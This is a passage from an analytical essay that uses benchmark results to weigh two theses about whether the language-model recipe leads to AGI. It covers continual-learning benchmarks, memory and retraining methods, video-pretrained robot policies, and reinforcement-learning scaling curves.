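A high score after a hundred tasks does not show that an agent learned anything from them, because a strong model might have scored as well on the first day. The remedy is to run the same system twice, once with its history and once with a reset before every task. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain as the difference in average reward, divided by the room for improvement:

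normalised gain = (*r*ₕ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

Here *r*ₕ is the average reward with the history, *r*₀ the average with resets and *r*ₘₐₓ the highest possible average. If the maximum is 1, a system that scores 0.40 with resets and 0.55 with its history has a gain of 25%.

The benchmark has six kinds of work, including software, sales forecasting, disease outbreaks and poker. Each contains a hidden pattern that the system can discover only by doing the work. In one, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes false.

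| Way of remembering | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Cost of a run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 (automatic retrieval) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
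| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| ACE (an edited playbook) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using systems designed to manage memory. Their figures support this for the notepad and ACE but not for Mem0, which did as well as the full history when both were tested with GPT-5.4. The agents often persisted in early mistakes despite feedback. In the epidemiology task they hardly learned, although experts had confirmed that the pattern was learnable.

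The best method in the table will also fail first in a long job, because it keeps the full history in context. These sequences have tens of problems, up to 90, but a full history of several years would not fit in any current context window. The 25% gain is relative to the task's maximum reward, so it does not mean the system learned a quarter of what a person would have.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied the same comparison to machine-learning research in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Five agents worked through nine families of tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind some data, with 30 minutes for each task. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their history led the reset agents by an average of 24 points out of 100. At the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Opus 5 finished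 0.9 points behind its reset version.

The main measure in this experiment averages the agent's best score so far over the whole 30 minutes, counting the score as zero until the agent submits a valid solution. By this measure, Kimi K3 gained 21.3 points from its history, and it submitted its first solution 9.2 minutes sooner. If a typical solution scores 0.7, starting 9.2 minutes sooner adds about 21 points, so the agent may have learned mostly how to get started. That is useful to an employer, but Patel's editors also do better work after a year. Giving agents relevant insights from earlier tasks changed how they began and searched but did not consistently improve the final result.

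The choice of tasks also affects the answer. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) compares sequences in which later tasks deliberately reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures with sequences in which nobody ensured any overlap. The sequences with deliberate reuse separated good memory designs from bad ones. In the others, memory mostly produced small gains and sometimes made the agent worse. A company could therefore get an impressive or a disappointing result from the same memory design by choosing the sequence.

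*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 professional jobs of five assignments each, and an agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next. The agent keeps its notes, but its weights stay frozen. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the jobs, with one chance to revise after feedback. A system that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it unlocked would pass 46% of the assignments and finish 24% of the jobs. Later assignments may be harder, so the scores could still reflect some learning, but detecting it from completion rates would require a reset run.

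Under N, models should gain more from notes as they get larger and better trained, since scaling has to supply any note-taking skill they lack. The results so far don't show this. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6 in one benchmark, and in the research tasks Opus 5 gained 7.5 points while Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.9. This is only weak evidence against N, however, because a better model has less to gain from experience with easy tasks. A clearer test would track the normalised gain over several generations of models on tasks that remain hard without experience.

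### Retraining on deployment records

A company can also save records of its model's work, select the useful ones and train the model on them every few weeks. This stores the experience in weights, either by updating all of the model's weights or by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, describes a gradual path in which developers fine-tune the model every week and eventually every day. He calls the early version janky and expects more elegant methods to replace it. In 2025 he gave an even chance that online learning would arrive by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

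A small industry already sells learning after deployment. The start-up Trajectory, which has 18 employees and a valuation of $300 million, connects an open model to a customer's software, collects feedback on the model's work and retrains it automatically, according to Inc. Russia. Its customers include the legal AI company Harvey. Its founders compare ordinary models to very clever graduates in their first job, when employers value thirty years' experience more. For now, the company's own claims are the only evidence of how much its retraining narrows that gap.

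Patel doubts that reinforcement learning can do this well. He argues that his editors would never have improved if he had needed to build a special training environment for each part of their job. Greenblatt replied that people also seem to learn by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, so reinforcement learning could work in much the same way. He thinks AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but that these are differences of degree that shrink as the methods improve.

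*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* is the most direct comparison of such methods. It took one small model, Qwen3-8B, through several sequences of tasks and tested it on all of them after each stage. One sequence went from tool use to financial questions to biology, with 500 training examples for each. A method that rewrites the prompt gained almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. The only method that finished at or above the original model's level in all three subjects was SDFT, a kind of self-distillation that trains the model to stay close to its previous version's answers while it learns.

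Staying close to what a model has already learned is a mistake when that knowledge is wrong. Another sequence used both facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and facts that had not. SDFT corrupted unchanged facts, and its score on them fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did better, ending slightly above the untrained model on average. But GRPO got worse on both past and future years when the task was to predict share prices from company filings, where the feedback is mostly noise.

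Customer feedback is often noisy and the facts of a business keep changing, so a retraining service would face both problems. The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model without reasoning, and a larger one might do better. Retraining also requires access to a company's records, and many companies won't let a supplier train on their internal documents, which is one reason to keep the information in notes instead. Each new version needs testing before release, so a model retrained weekly is still several days behind on what has happened at the office.

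### Weights that change during use

Test-time training removes this delay. When a document arrives, the software runs a few steps of gradient descent on it, for example by having the model predict the document's words, and the model then answers the user with slightly altered weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, treats such updates as one of several ways models now learn after release. The updates amount to continual learning only if the system keeps them. In-place TTT, one of the methods in the Qwen3-8B comparison, discarded its changes after every input, so it could not accumulate anything and learned little, though it also forgot little. Results were also mostly flat for Cartridges, which freezes the model and trains a small component for each stage.

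In SEAL, a self-editing method that researchers at MIT published in 2025, a model reads a passage and writes training material based on it. Gradient descent on this material updates the model, and reinforcement learning trains it to write the kinds of material that improve its later answers. However, the model still gradually forgets what it learned from earlier updates as new ones accumulate. The method also takes a lot of compute, because evaluating each candidate piece of training material requires a small training run.

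Nested Learning, a Google proposal of late 2025, addresses the fading by updating different parts of a network at different speeds. Fast parts change after a few tokens, while slow parts change rarely, which protects older knowledge from being overwritten by the latest document. In October 2026 Behrouz, who led that work, and Mirrokni added a separate phase for absorbing new material, which they call sleep. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents it as a way for a language model to keep integrating new facts and to reason better while limiting catastrophic forgetting. These are its developers' aims, and a convincing test would have to follow one model through months of varied work.

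*Auto-Dreamer* (2026) has an offline phase that reorganises an agent's notes but leaves its weights frozen, so it differs from the method above despite the similar vocabulary. A headline about a model that learns while it dreams could describe either method.

Any system with weights personalized to each user is harder to serve. Today thousands of users can share one copy of a model on the same chips, but a model that learns each user's habits needs a separate set of weight changes for each user, even if the set is small. The company also loses some control, because its customers are no longer using quite the same model it tested before release.

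These methods are hard to place on either side of the border between N and D, which a system crosses when two of the three answers about network, objective and data have changed. Nested Learning changes the network, but a model trained this way on ordinary text still predicts tokens and gets most of its ability from what people wrote. If it later spends years learning from its own results under a new kind of signal, its objective and data change too, and it crosses the border, though the crossing may be gradual.

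### Learners built to keep learning

Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab want agents that never stop learning. These agents update their weights for as long as they run, so they need no separate archive, and there is no division between training and use.

An agent of this kind starts out knowing nothing, so someone has to pay for its early learning. A language model gets the equivalent from existing text, which is mostly free, and this explains much of why companies prefer to start there. A mistake is also harder to undo when everything the agent learns later builds on it.

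Sutton and colleagues reported in 2024 that ordinary deep networks also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new if they are trained on one task after another for long enough. This loss of plasticity is almost the opposite of catastrophic forgetting, and a network can have both problems. The researchers' remedy, which continually resets a few of the units that contribute least, worked in experiments on networks far smaller than a frontier model. No learner of this kind yet does general office work, and neither company has published a result showing that one can.

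### Whether a model can imitate learning

Supporters of N often say that a language model could pick up the skill of learning from its training data, which is full of people learning things. Byrnes's essay of March 2026, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that this is impossible in practice. Suppose a program learns a video game by reinforcement learning over millions of steps, with its weights changing at each one, and a transformer is trained to continue a record of the program's play from every stage. The transformer's weights are fixed once its training ends, so to play as the program would after another million steps, it has to work out the effect of a million weight updates using only the temporary activity inside its network.

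Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a million steps of learning will produce is to perform them. But then the system is learning through ordinary code that updates real weights, instead of by imitation. For the same reason, he thinks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can't teach a frozen model to learn continually either.

Byrnes illustrates it with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on data without linear algebra, or anything that depends on it, and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and the fixed number of layers, to which Anil also objects, limits how far a network can build one concept on another before it must produce a token. At the next token it starts again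 from the same weights. A human student can build up the concepts over weeks, because her brain changes as she reads and ideas that made no sense a month ago become familiar.

The obvious reply is that the model can write its ideas down. A model with 100 layers that reasons for 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layers of computation in sequence. One reader suggested that a model might write an explanation so well suited to itself that its early layers would be enough to understand the idea, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations. Byrnes answered that the notes are just another textbook, which the model again has to understand from scratch. Each token passes very little information to the next, which is a problem for the optimistic view. But Byrnes has not shown that a good enough textbook is impossible, and he says himself that nobody has done his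 experiment.

His claim has limits beyond the exception for unlimited computing power, which people tend to leave out when they repeat it. He conceded that in the essay he had not distinguished carefully enough between models trained only by imitation and models also trained with reinforcement learning. Most importantly, the claim does not cover a language model inside a program that keeps collecting data and updating the weights, which would be real continual learning by his own definition. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but he did not argue for this in the essay.

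Even if Byrnes is entirely right, language models could learn continually by retraining. The argument applies most strongly to frozen models that rely on notes, and the most practical reply is that such workarounds may be good enough. On this prosaic view, most of the benefit of continual learning requires no theoretical breakthrough. Developers already reward a model for finishing a task. They could instead let it write notes after one task, give it those notes for another, and reward it for its combined success on both. A business's private details would stay in the notes, outside the training data.

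This proposal is easy to try, stays inside the recipe, and doesn't require a model to reinvent linear algebra. Most jobs consist of known concepts in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as one firm's invoices or one editor's taste, and a model may need only to record the arrangement. The same reader argued that even in AI research, much remains to be done with concepts the models already know. Byrnes's objection would still apply to work that keeps producing new concepts, and whether AGI has to do that work on its own depends on how AGI is defined.

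### A test to fix in advance

In the earlier table of Newman's signs, a breakthrough in continuous learning had a probability of 0.3 under N and 0.6 under D. The likelihood ratio for such a breakthrough should depend on how the system learned, so the figures below split each probability by which method succeeds first. Like the earlier figures, they are illustrative.

| Method that succeeds first | Probability under N | Probability under D | Ratio |
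|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, with frozen weights | 0.12 | 0.04 | 3.0 |
| Frequent retraining of a language model | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Some weights of a language model change during use | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| A learner designed to learn continually | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

Successful learning through notes would favour N, because the present recipe would have overcome the obstacle its critics name most often. A learner with a different algorithm would favour D by about 13 to 1, provided it could do general work. Updating the weights of a pretrained language model, whether weekly or during a conversation, is close to neutral because N and D both allow for it and people would still disagree about what to call the result.

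A usable test could start from Patel's video editor, who should understand the channel after six months as well as a human would. Suppose an independent group invents a company whose products, house style and procedures appear in no training data, and writes 600 tasks for it, to do in order, with two changes of procedure along the way. Professionals new to the company work through them to set the human gain. The AI system does the same tasks in four versions:

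- with everything it has learned;
- with a complete reset before each task;
- with its notes but the weights it had at release;
- with its updated weights but no notes.

The system passes if, by the end of 2028, it improves at least 75% as much as the median professional, is still improving over the last hundred tasks, and loses no more than two points on a fixed set of unrelated tasks. The reset version must get as much time per task as the full version, including time spent on notes, so that a quick start doesn't count as better work.

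If the version with notes and original weights keeps at least 80% of the gain, the success is evidence for N. If the gain is mostly in the weights, whether the success favours N or D depends on the answers to the three questions about network, objective and data, and one changed answer should not shift anyone's view much. A failure would also be evidence. If a frozen model with notes has a 40% chance of passing by then under N and 10% under D, its failure favours D by 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1.

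## Robots trained from video

Unlike office work, most physical work leaves no written record that a language model can learn from, but people have filmed a great deal of it. A video of someone lifting a cup shows how the cup moves, but it doesn't contain the motor commands that would make a robot's arm do the same. Laboratories usually get those commands by teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Every hour of this data takes an hour of an operator's time, so collections run to thousands of hours, whereas a single training set of internet video can contain more than a million.

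Robots that learned mainly from video would seem to support D, because text contains little information about how firmly to hold an egg, while robots that ran on a language model would seem to support N. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are harder to count as evidence for either, partly because developers of each kind of system have borrowed methods from the other.

### From pixels to movements

A policy is the software that turns what a robot's cameras show, and usually an instruction, into the next movements. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, split the job into two predictions:

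P(frames, movements | past) = P(frames | past) × P(movements | frames, past)

"Past" covers the instruction, the earlier images and the position of the robot's joints. The first factor predicts how the scene will look over the next second or two. A model can learn most of this from ordinary video. The second factor, called inverse dynamics, gives the movements that would produce the predicted frames. If the predicted frame shows the gripper three centimetres further left, the robot should move it three centimetres left. Learning this factor takes robot data, but should take much less than learning the whole skill from demonstrations.

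Some systems don't use learned inverse dynamics. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes one method in which software tracks an object through a generated video and moves the gripper along the same path, on the assumption that the object won't shift in its grip. A planner instead starts with many candidate movements, predicts the result of each, and picks the one whose result comes closest to a goal.

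Developers start from three kinds of pretrained model:

| | Language-based policy | Video-based policy | Abstract predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual name | Vision-language-action model | World-action model | Joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) |
| Pretraining | Images with text | Generating video | Predicting representations of video |
| Source of the movements | The network outputs them | The network outputs them, often with predicted frames | A planner searches for them |

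The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that a language-based policy learns the names and meanings of objects in pretraining but can learn physics only from robot actions. *SUAVE* (2026) adds that such a policy can't train on video that lacks action labels, because its training error is defined over actions.

A language-based policy still follows the language-model recipe, because its competence comes mostly from human text, captioned pictures and demonstrations. Video-based policies and abstract predictors are trained on a different objective. If raw footage also counts as a different source of competence, they do not follow the recipe, though teleoperators still supply the examples of movement.

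### V-JEPA 2

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* is the best-known abstract predictor. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network of up to a billion parameters to predict representations of hidden parts of internet videos, using more than a million hours of video and no information about actions. They then froze that network and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, to predict how a robot's movement would change the representation of the scene.

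The second stage used less than 62 hours of robot video. The clips included failures and had no labels for the task or its outcome, but they recorded the gripper's position in every frame, so the researchers could calculate each movement. The phrase "without action labels" therefore applies only to the million hours of video used in the first stage.

To control a robot, the user supplies a picture of the goal. The planner then looks for the sequence of movements *a* that minimises

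E(*a*) = ‖P(*a*; *s*, *z*) − *z*ₘ‖₁

Here *s* is the gripper's current state, *z* represents the current image, *z*ₘ represents the goal image, and P predicts the representation after the movements. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The planner draws 800 random candidates, keeps the best, draws new candidates around them and repeats. The robot makes the first movement, takes another picture and plans again, at about 16 seconds per movement.

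Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained first on more than a million robot trajectories and then on the collection that V-JEPA 2's robot clips came from. The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 (%) | Octo (%) |
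|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

V-JEPA 2 did better with only 23,000 robot trajectories, so what it learned from video probably replaced a good deal of robot experience. However, it had help that a household robot wouldn't get. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages and the final goal. They also tried several camera positions before they found one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

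A second comparison used Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. With the same kind of planner and in the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 50%, while Cosmos failed every trial with both objects. This agrees with LeCun's argument for predicting representations instead of pixels. But the search with Cosmos was also much less thorough, since it covered only a tenth as many candidates and still took four minutes per movement.

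Neither comparison system was a strong policy built on a large language model, so these results provide little evidence for choosing between N and D. They do show that a system pretrained without text can learn enough about objects to control a robot.

### A video generator against language-based policies

Ye and colleagues at Nvidia made a more relevant comparison with DreamZero, which they built on a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Operators teleoperated a two-armed robot for about 500 hours in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants, and avoided repeating the same task many times. The team compared DreamZero with Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, using two versions of each. One version had only vision-language pretraining, and the other had also been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. The team then trained all the models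 on the same 500 hours.

The main score was task progress, which gives partial credit. In unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects, DreamZero averaged 62.2% on tasks from the training data, compared with 27.4% for the best competing model. On ten tasks not in that data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. The competing models without earlier robot training scored close to zero on both sets.

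Partial credit makes all of these robots look more capable than they are. In a similar test on a single-armed robot, DreamZero made 49% progress on new tasks but completed only 22.5% of them. GR00T completed 12.5% and π0.5 completed 7.5%.

The results favour video as preparation for new movements, but DreamZero differed from its rivals in more than its pretraining. It also predicted future frames while it learned from the robot data, which gave it far more feedback from each hour of data. When the researchers added 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations for each of three jobs, its lead disappeared on shirt folding and table clearing and remained only on fruit packing. A company that wants a robot to do one job well may therefore have little reason to prefer DreamZero.

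DreamZero also learned from video without action labels. People filmed 12 minutes of themselves doing nine of the new tasks, and the researchers mixed this footage into further training. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, with standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 points. If the two measurements are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(7.6² + 10.4²), or about 13 points, so the 16-point gain could easily be luck. The result is a promising sign that a robot can learn a task by seeing it done, but because the footage showed the same tasks as the test, we can't infer from it what a million hours of miscellaneous video would add.

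Generating video takes a lot of computation. DreamZero updates its plan about seven times a second on two of Nvidia's data-centre chips, while some language-based policies run at more than twenty updates a second on a consumer graphics card. An earlier video-based system, Cosmos Policy, ran at about 0.2 updates a second, according to *TAPESTRY* (2026). DreamZero also uses only about six seconds of past video, so it would need another system to keep track of a long task.

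### Pretraining and prediction, separated

Ye and colleagues changed the pretrained model and the training objective together. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of these two changes. They trained policies with three kinds of objective. The first used only the robot's actions. The second also required the network to generate future images. The third, which they call foresight, instead required it to predict numerical features of the future images, and they removed the extra components after training.

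The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that changes camera angles, lighting, wording and other conditions. Where Yu and colleagues tried several kinds of target for the foresight objective, the table gives the result for the best one.

| Pretrained model | Actions only (%) | With image generation (%) | With foresight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan, a video generator | 45.55 | 55.31 | 64.54 |
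| Ovis-U1, an image generator | 61.35 | 65.27 | 79.95 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, a vision-language model | 77.03 | – | 81.14 |

Predicting the future helped every policy, including the one built on a vision-language model. So part of DreamZero's advantage may come from an objective that language-based policies can adopt. When they predicted the future, the policies built on the image generator and the vision-language model scored within 1.19 points of each other, a difference within the noise of a test with 1,506 trials. The policy built on the video generator scored well below both, mostly because it performed poorly with changed camera angles.

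The order was different on another simulated test, RoboTwin 2.0, where the video generator with foresight scored 91.4% and the vision-language model scored 89.8%. The networks also differed in how they connected vision to movement, and Yu and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But if a million hours of video gave a robot something that text and pictures could not, the video generator's advantage would probably be larger and more consistent.

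In one experiment, only the pretraining changed. The video-based policy scored 97.45% on the easier LIBERO test when it started from the pretrained generator and 71.15% when the same network started from random weights. With a different foresight target, the scores were 97.65% and 84.40%. Video pretraining therefore helps a lot compared with no pretraining. To address the dispute between N and D, the same experiment would need language pretraining in place of the random weights.

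The foresight results only partly support LeCun's position. Predicting features worked better than generating images, as he would expect. But for the video generator, the best features to predict came from a simple image compressor, and even a network with random weights supplied better ones than the pretrained generator did. Features apparently don't have to capture the meaning of a scene to be useful targets.

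### More hours of human video

Researchers can also vary the amount of video. Much of the recent work uses first-person footage, in which a head-mounted camera records the wearer's hands. Software estimates the position of the wrist and fingertips in each frame. These positions serve as action labels, so a language-based policy can learn from human video.

*EgoScale* (2026) trained a language-based policy on more than 20,000 hours of human video. The policy's error in predicting hand movements fell by a steady amount each time the hours doubled, with no sign of levelling off. *EgoScale* also reports that this error strongly predicted performance on real robots. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, puts average task completion at 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video and 0.71 with 20,000. Training also used about 50 hours of human recordings that closely matched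 the robot's cameras and hands, and about four hours of robot data.

Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours takes about 4.3 doublings, so each doubling raised completion by roughly 9.5 percentage points. At that rate, completion would reach 100% after three more doublings, at about 170,000 hours. The rate can't hold all the way to 100%, because the last failures are usually the hardest to remove, but a large company could afford to record that much footage. According to the survey, the robot hand in the main experiments was very similar to a human hand, and nobody knows how much the gains depend on that.

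*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison. They held the robot data at about 350 hours and varied the human footage from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. They did this for both a language-based policy with a 4-billion-parameter backbone (the pretrained network it is built on) and a video-based policy with a 14-billion-parameter backbone.

| Change from 1% to 100% of the human video | Language-based policy | Video-based policy |
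|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot data | −20.2% | −18.8% |
| Error in wrist position, simulated robot data | −14.6% | −9.6% |
| Success rate on simulated kitchen tasks | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

Both policies improved by similar amounts. Each success rate comes from 240 trials, and the final rates differ by only about four trials, so that difference could be luck, and so could each policy's improvement. The falls in error are better evidence, because Yuan and colleagues repeated the training three times and the average error on real robot data fell at every step. But errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not improve consistently. Estimated finger positions are noisy, and robot hands don't grip quite as human hands do, so robots may learn from video where to put their hands long before they learn fine finger movements such as threading a needle.

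A hundredfold increase in footage is about 6.6 doublings, so the success rates rose by less than one point per doubling, compared with 9.5 in the *EgoScale* figures. The tasks and measures differ, which probably explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues had far more robot data, since human video probably helps most when robot data is scarce.

Backbone size mattered more to the video-based policy. With a 5-billion-parameter generator instead of a 14-billion-parameter one, it struggled to use extra footage, while the language-based policy gained about as much with 4 billion parameters as with 8 billion. DreamZero showed a similar pattern in tests by Ye and colleagues. The 5-billion-parameter version made 21% progress on simple tasks and the 14-billion-parameter version made 50%, while language-based policies of both sizes made none. The researchers traced most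 of DreamZero's failures to mistakes in the video it generated. If those mistakes become rarer as generators grow, video-based policies could pull ahead. Two sizes can't establish a scaling law, though, and Ye and colleagues say evidence for one is still lacking.

These curves don't test video without action labels, since both studies supplied estimated hand positions. They also give little reason to change the odds between N and D, because the same footage improved a policy of each kind, which is roughly what either thesis would predict.

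### Generated worlds

Robots could also practise inside a video model. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a realistic scene that responds to a user or a software agent. Transformer reports that an agent can stay in one of these scenes for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs says that Genie 3 and its own generator produce "what a viewer would see, not what is". That is a serious fault for training, because a robot practising on a generated drawer needs the drawer to stick where a real one would, not just look convincing as it opens.

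Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, calls today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". If he is right, their current failures are weak evidence against D, since GPT-2 would have been a poor guide to what later language models could do. But world models would need much more data to improve as much as language models have since GPT-2, and first-person video of ordinary chores is much harder to collect than text. Startups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

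### What teleoperation shows

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms. People can learn "with very little training" to do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, so the motors and cameras must be good enough for that work. He says robotics would largely be solved if an AI system could learn as a person does. Since none can, companies have to send robots into a thousand homes to learn to pick up dishes. Steven Byrnes's definition of AGI also requires the ability to learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours.

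The argument is convincing about hardware, at least for jobs that people have done by remote control. It is weaker about data, because the operator already has a lifetime of practice at handling objects. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, which is much more than the 20,000 hours in *EgoScale* but less than an eighth of the video used for V-JEPA 2. Robots can already have more footage than a person ever sees, but they lack a record of what the person was trying to do, what she felt in her fingers and how she corrected herself when an object slipped.

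A robot with long prior training can also adapt quickly. After its 500 hours on one robot, DreamZero learned to control a different one from 30 minutes of recordings, and it could then pick up and place objects that weren't in them. The two robots had similar grippers, and the tasks were much simpler than those a human operator could manage. Still, as in Patel's example, long general experience was followed by brief practice on a new machine. *Zero-WAM* (2026) shortens the last step further, with a policy designed to perform an unfamiliar task by following a video of a human doing it, supplied when the robot is given the task.

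Patel's argument shows that present systems lack something, but not that language models can't acquire it. He rejects the usual reply, that language models will do the missing research, because he finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for AGI. That is a reason to doubt N, but it rests on a judgement about research ability that the teleoperation evidence doesn't settle.

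Robots may be relevant even if AGI is defined by remote work, because teleoperating a robot is remote work. The operator watches a camera feed and sends commands through a computer. A system that couldn't do this would fail at one kind of remote work, although it could still meet a definition that requires only "nearly all" such work.

The job would make a good test for a frontier language model. Researchers could give the model the operator's camera feed and controls for a robot that doesn't appear in its training data, then allow it the same three hours of practice as a group of human beginners. The robot should wait between movements, as it did in the V-JEPA 2 experiments, so that slow responses aren't mistaken for poor understanding. If the model did as well as the median beginner on household tasks it hadn't practised, that would be good evidence for N on either definition of AGI. If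 it succeeded only by handing control to a separate video-based policy, it would be hard to tell how much of the success was due to the language model.

### Results that would discriminate

If training on video makes robots more dexterous, that is only modest evidence for D, because the most valuable remote work doesn't involve handling physical objects. It would be stronger evidence if learning from video improved planning, negotiation or scientific reasoning. Transformer describes the hope that a world model could learn cause and effect abstractly enough to break a goal such as "launch in a new market" into steps.

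The robot experiments above don't test this. The nearest result comes from Assran and colleagues, who connected V-JEPA 2's video network to a language model and asked it questions about videos. The combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest and 76.9 on TempCompass, both records for models with about 8 billion parameters. But the questions are about what happens in the videos, and a language model answers them. Robotics researchers have little reason to test their models on contract law, so the lack of such results in their papers isn't evidence that video doesn't help.

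A suitable experiment would train two large networks of equal size with equal computing power, one to predict representations of unlabelled video and the other to predict text tokens, and attach the same small language model to each. Researchers would then test both combinations on planning and reasoning problems that involve no physical objects. The result would strongly favour D if the video-trained network did better and its lead widened over at least two tenfold increases in computing power. Adding video to an ordinary language model's training data would prove much less, because multimodal models are already part of the recipe.

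The comparison should use two robot policies, one built on a language-based pretrained model and the other on a video-based model of the same size. Both should have the same robot data, foresight objective and connection to the motors. The pretraining video should have no action labels, and the policies should be tested on unfamiliar robots in real homes. If the video-based policy completed twice as many tasks, and its lead grew with each tenfold increase in video, the gap would be hard to attribute to anything except pretraining.

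The table gives illustrative probabilities that each outcome will happen by the end of 2030, first under N and then under D, for both definitions of AGI. A ratio above 1 favours N.

| Outcome | If AGI includes physical skill | If AGI means remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Language-based robots learn unfamiliar household jobs within hours | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.3 |
| Only robots pretrained mainly on video do so | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
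| Video pretraining beats text pretraining on non-physical problems | 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1 |

A video-trained network that planned a product launch better than a language model would favour D by 10 to 1 on either definition.

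## Whether reasoning models keep improving with scale

Reasoning models test the narrow thesis more directly than robots do, because companies are now scaling the language-model recipe hardest in these models. If the gains run out while people can still afford more computing power, that would be strong evidence against the narrow thesis. If the gains continue, their value as evidence depends on which tasks improve.

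### Training longer and thinking longer

A company can scale the computing power used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is trial-and-error training on problems with automatic checks. It can also scale the computing power used for each answer, which depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes before its final answer. The company pays for RLVR once per model, while the cost of answering recurs with every question.

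RLVR makes long chains of thought worthwhile by teaching a model to use them well. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought, about 30 times as long in his example. He estimates that the RLVR training added about 1% to the cost of making the model, but that each answer then cost 30 times as much.

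When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Ord reads one as covering a hundredfold increase in computation per answer and the other as covering a hundredfold increase in RLVR. The first increase raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and the second raised it from about 33% to 66%. A tenfold increase in computation per answer therefore added about 30 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in RLVR added about half that.

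### A curve with a ceiling

Straight lines on such charts can't continue forever, since no score exceeds 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) finding out what shape the whole curve has. They settled on:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on problems held out from training, and R₀ is its starting value. C is the computing power spent on RLVR, and A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. Cₘ is the midpoint, the computing power at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around it.

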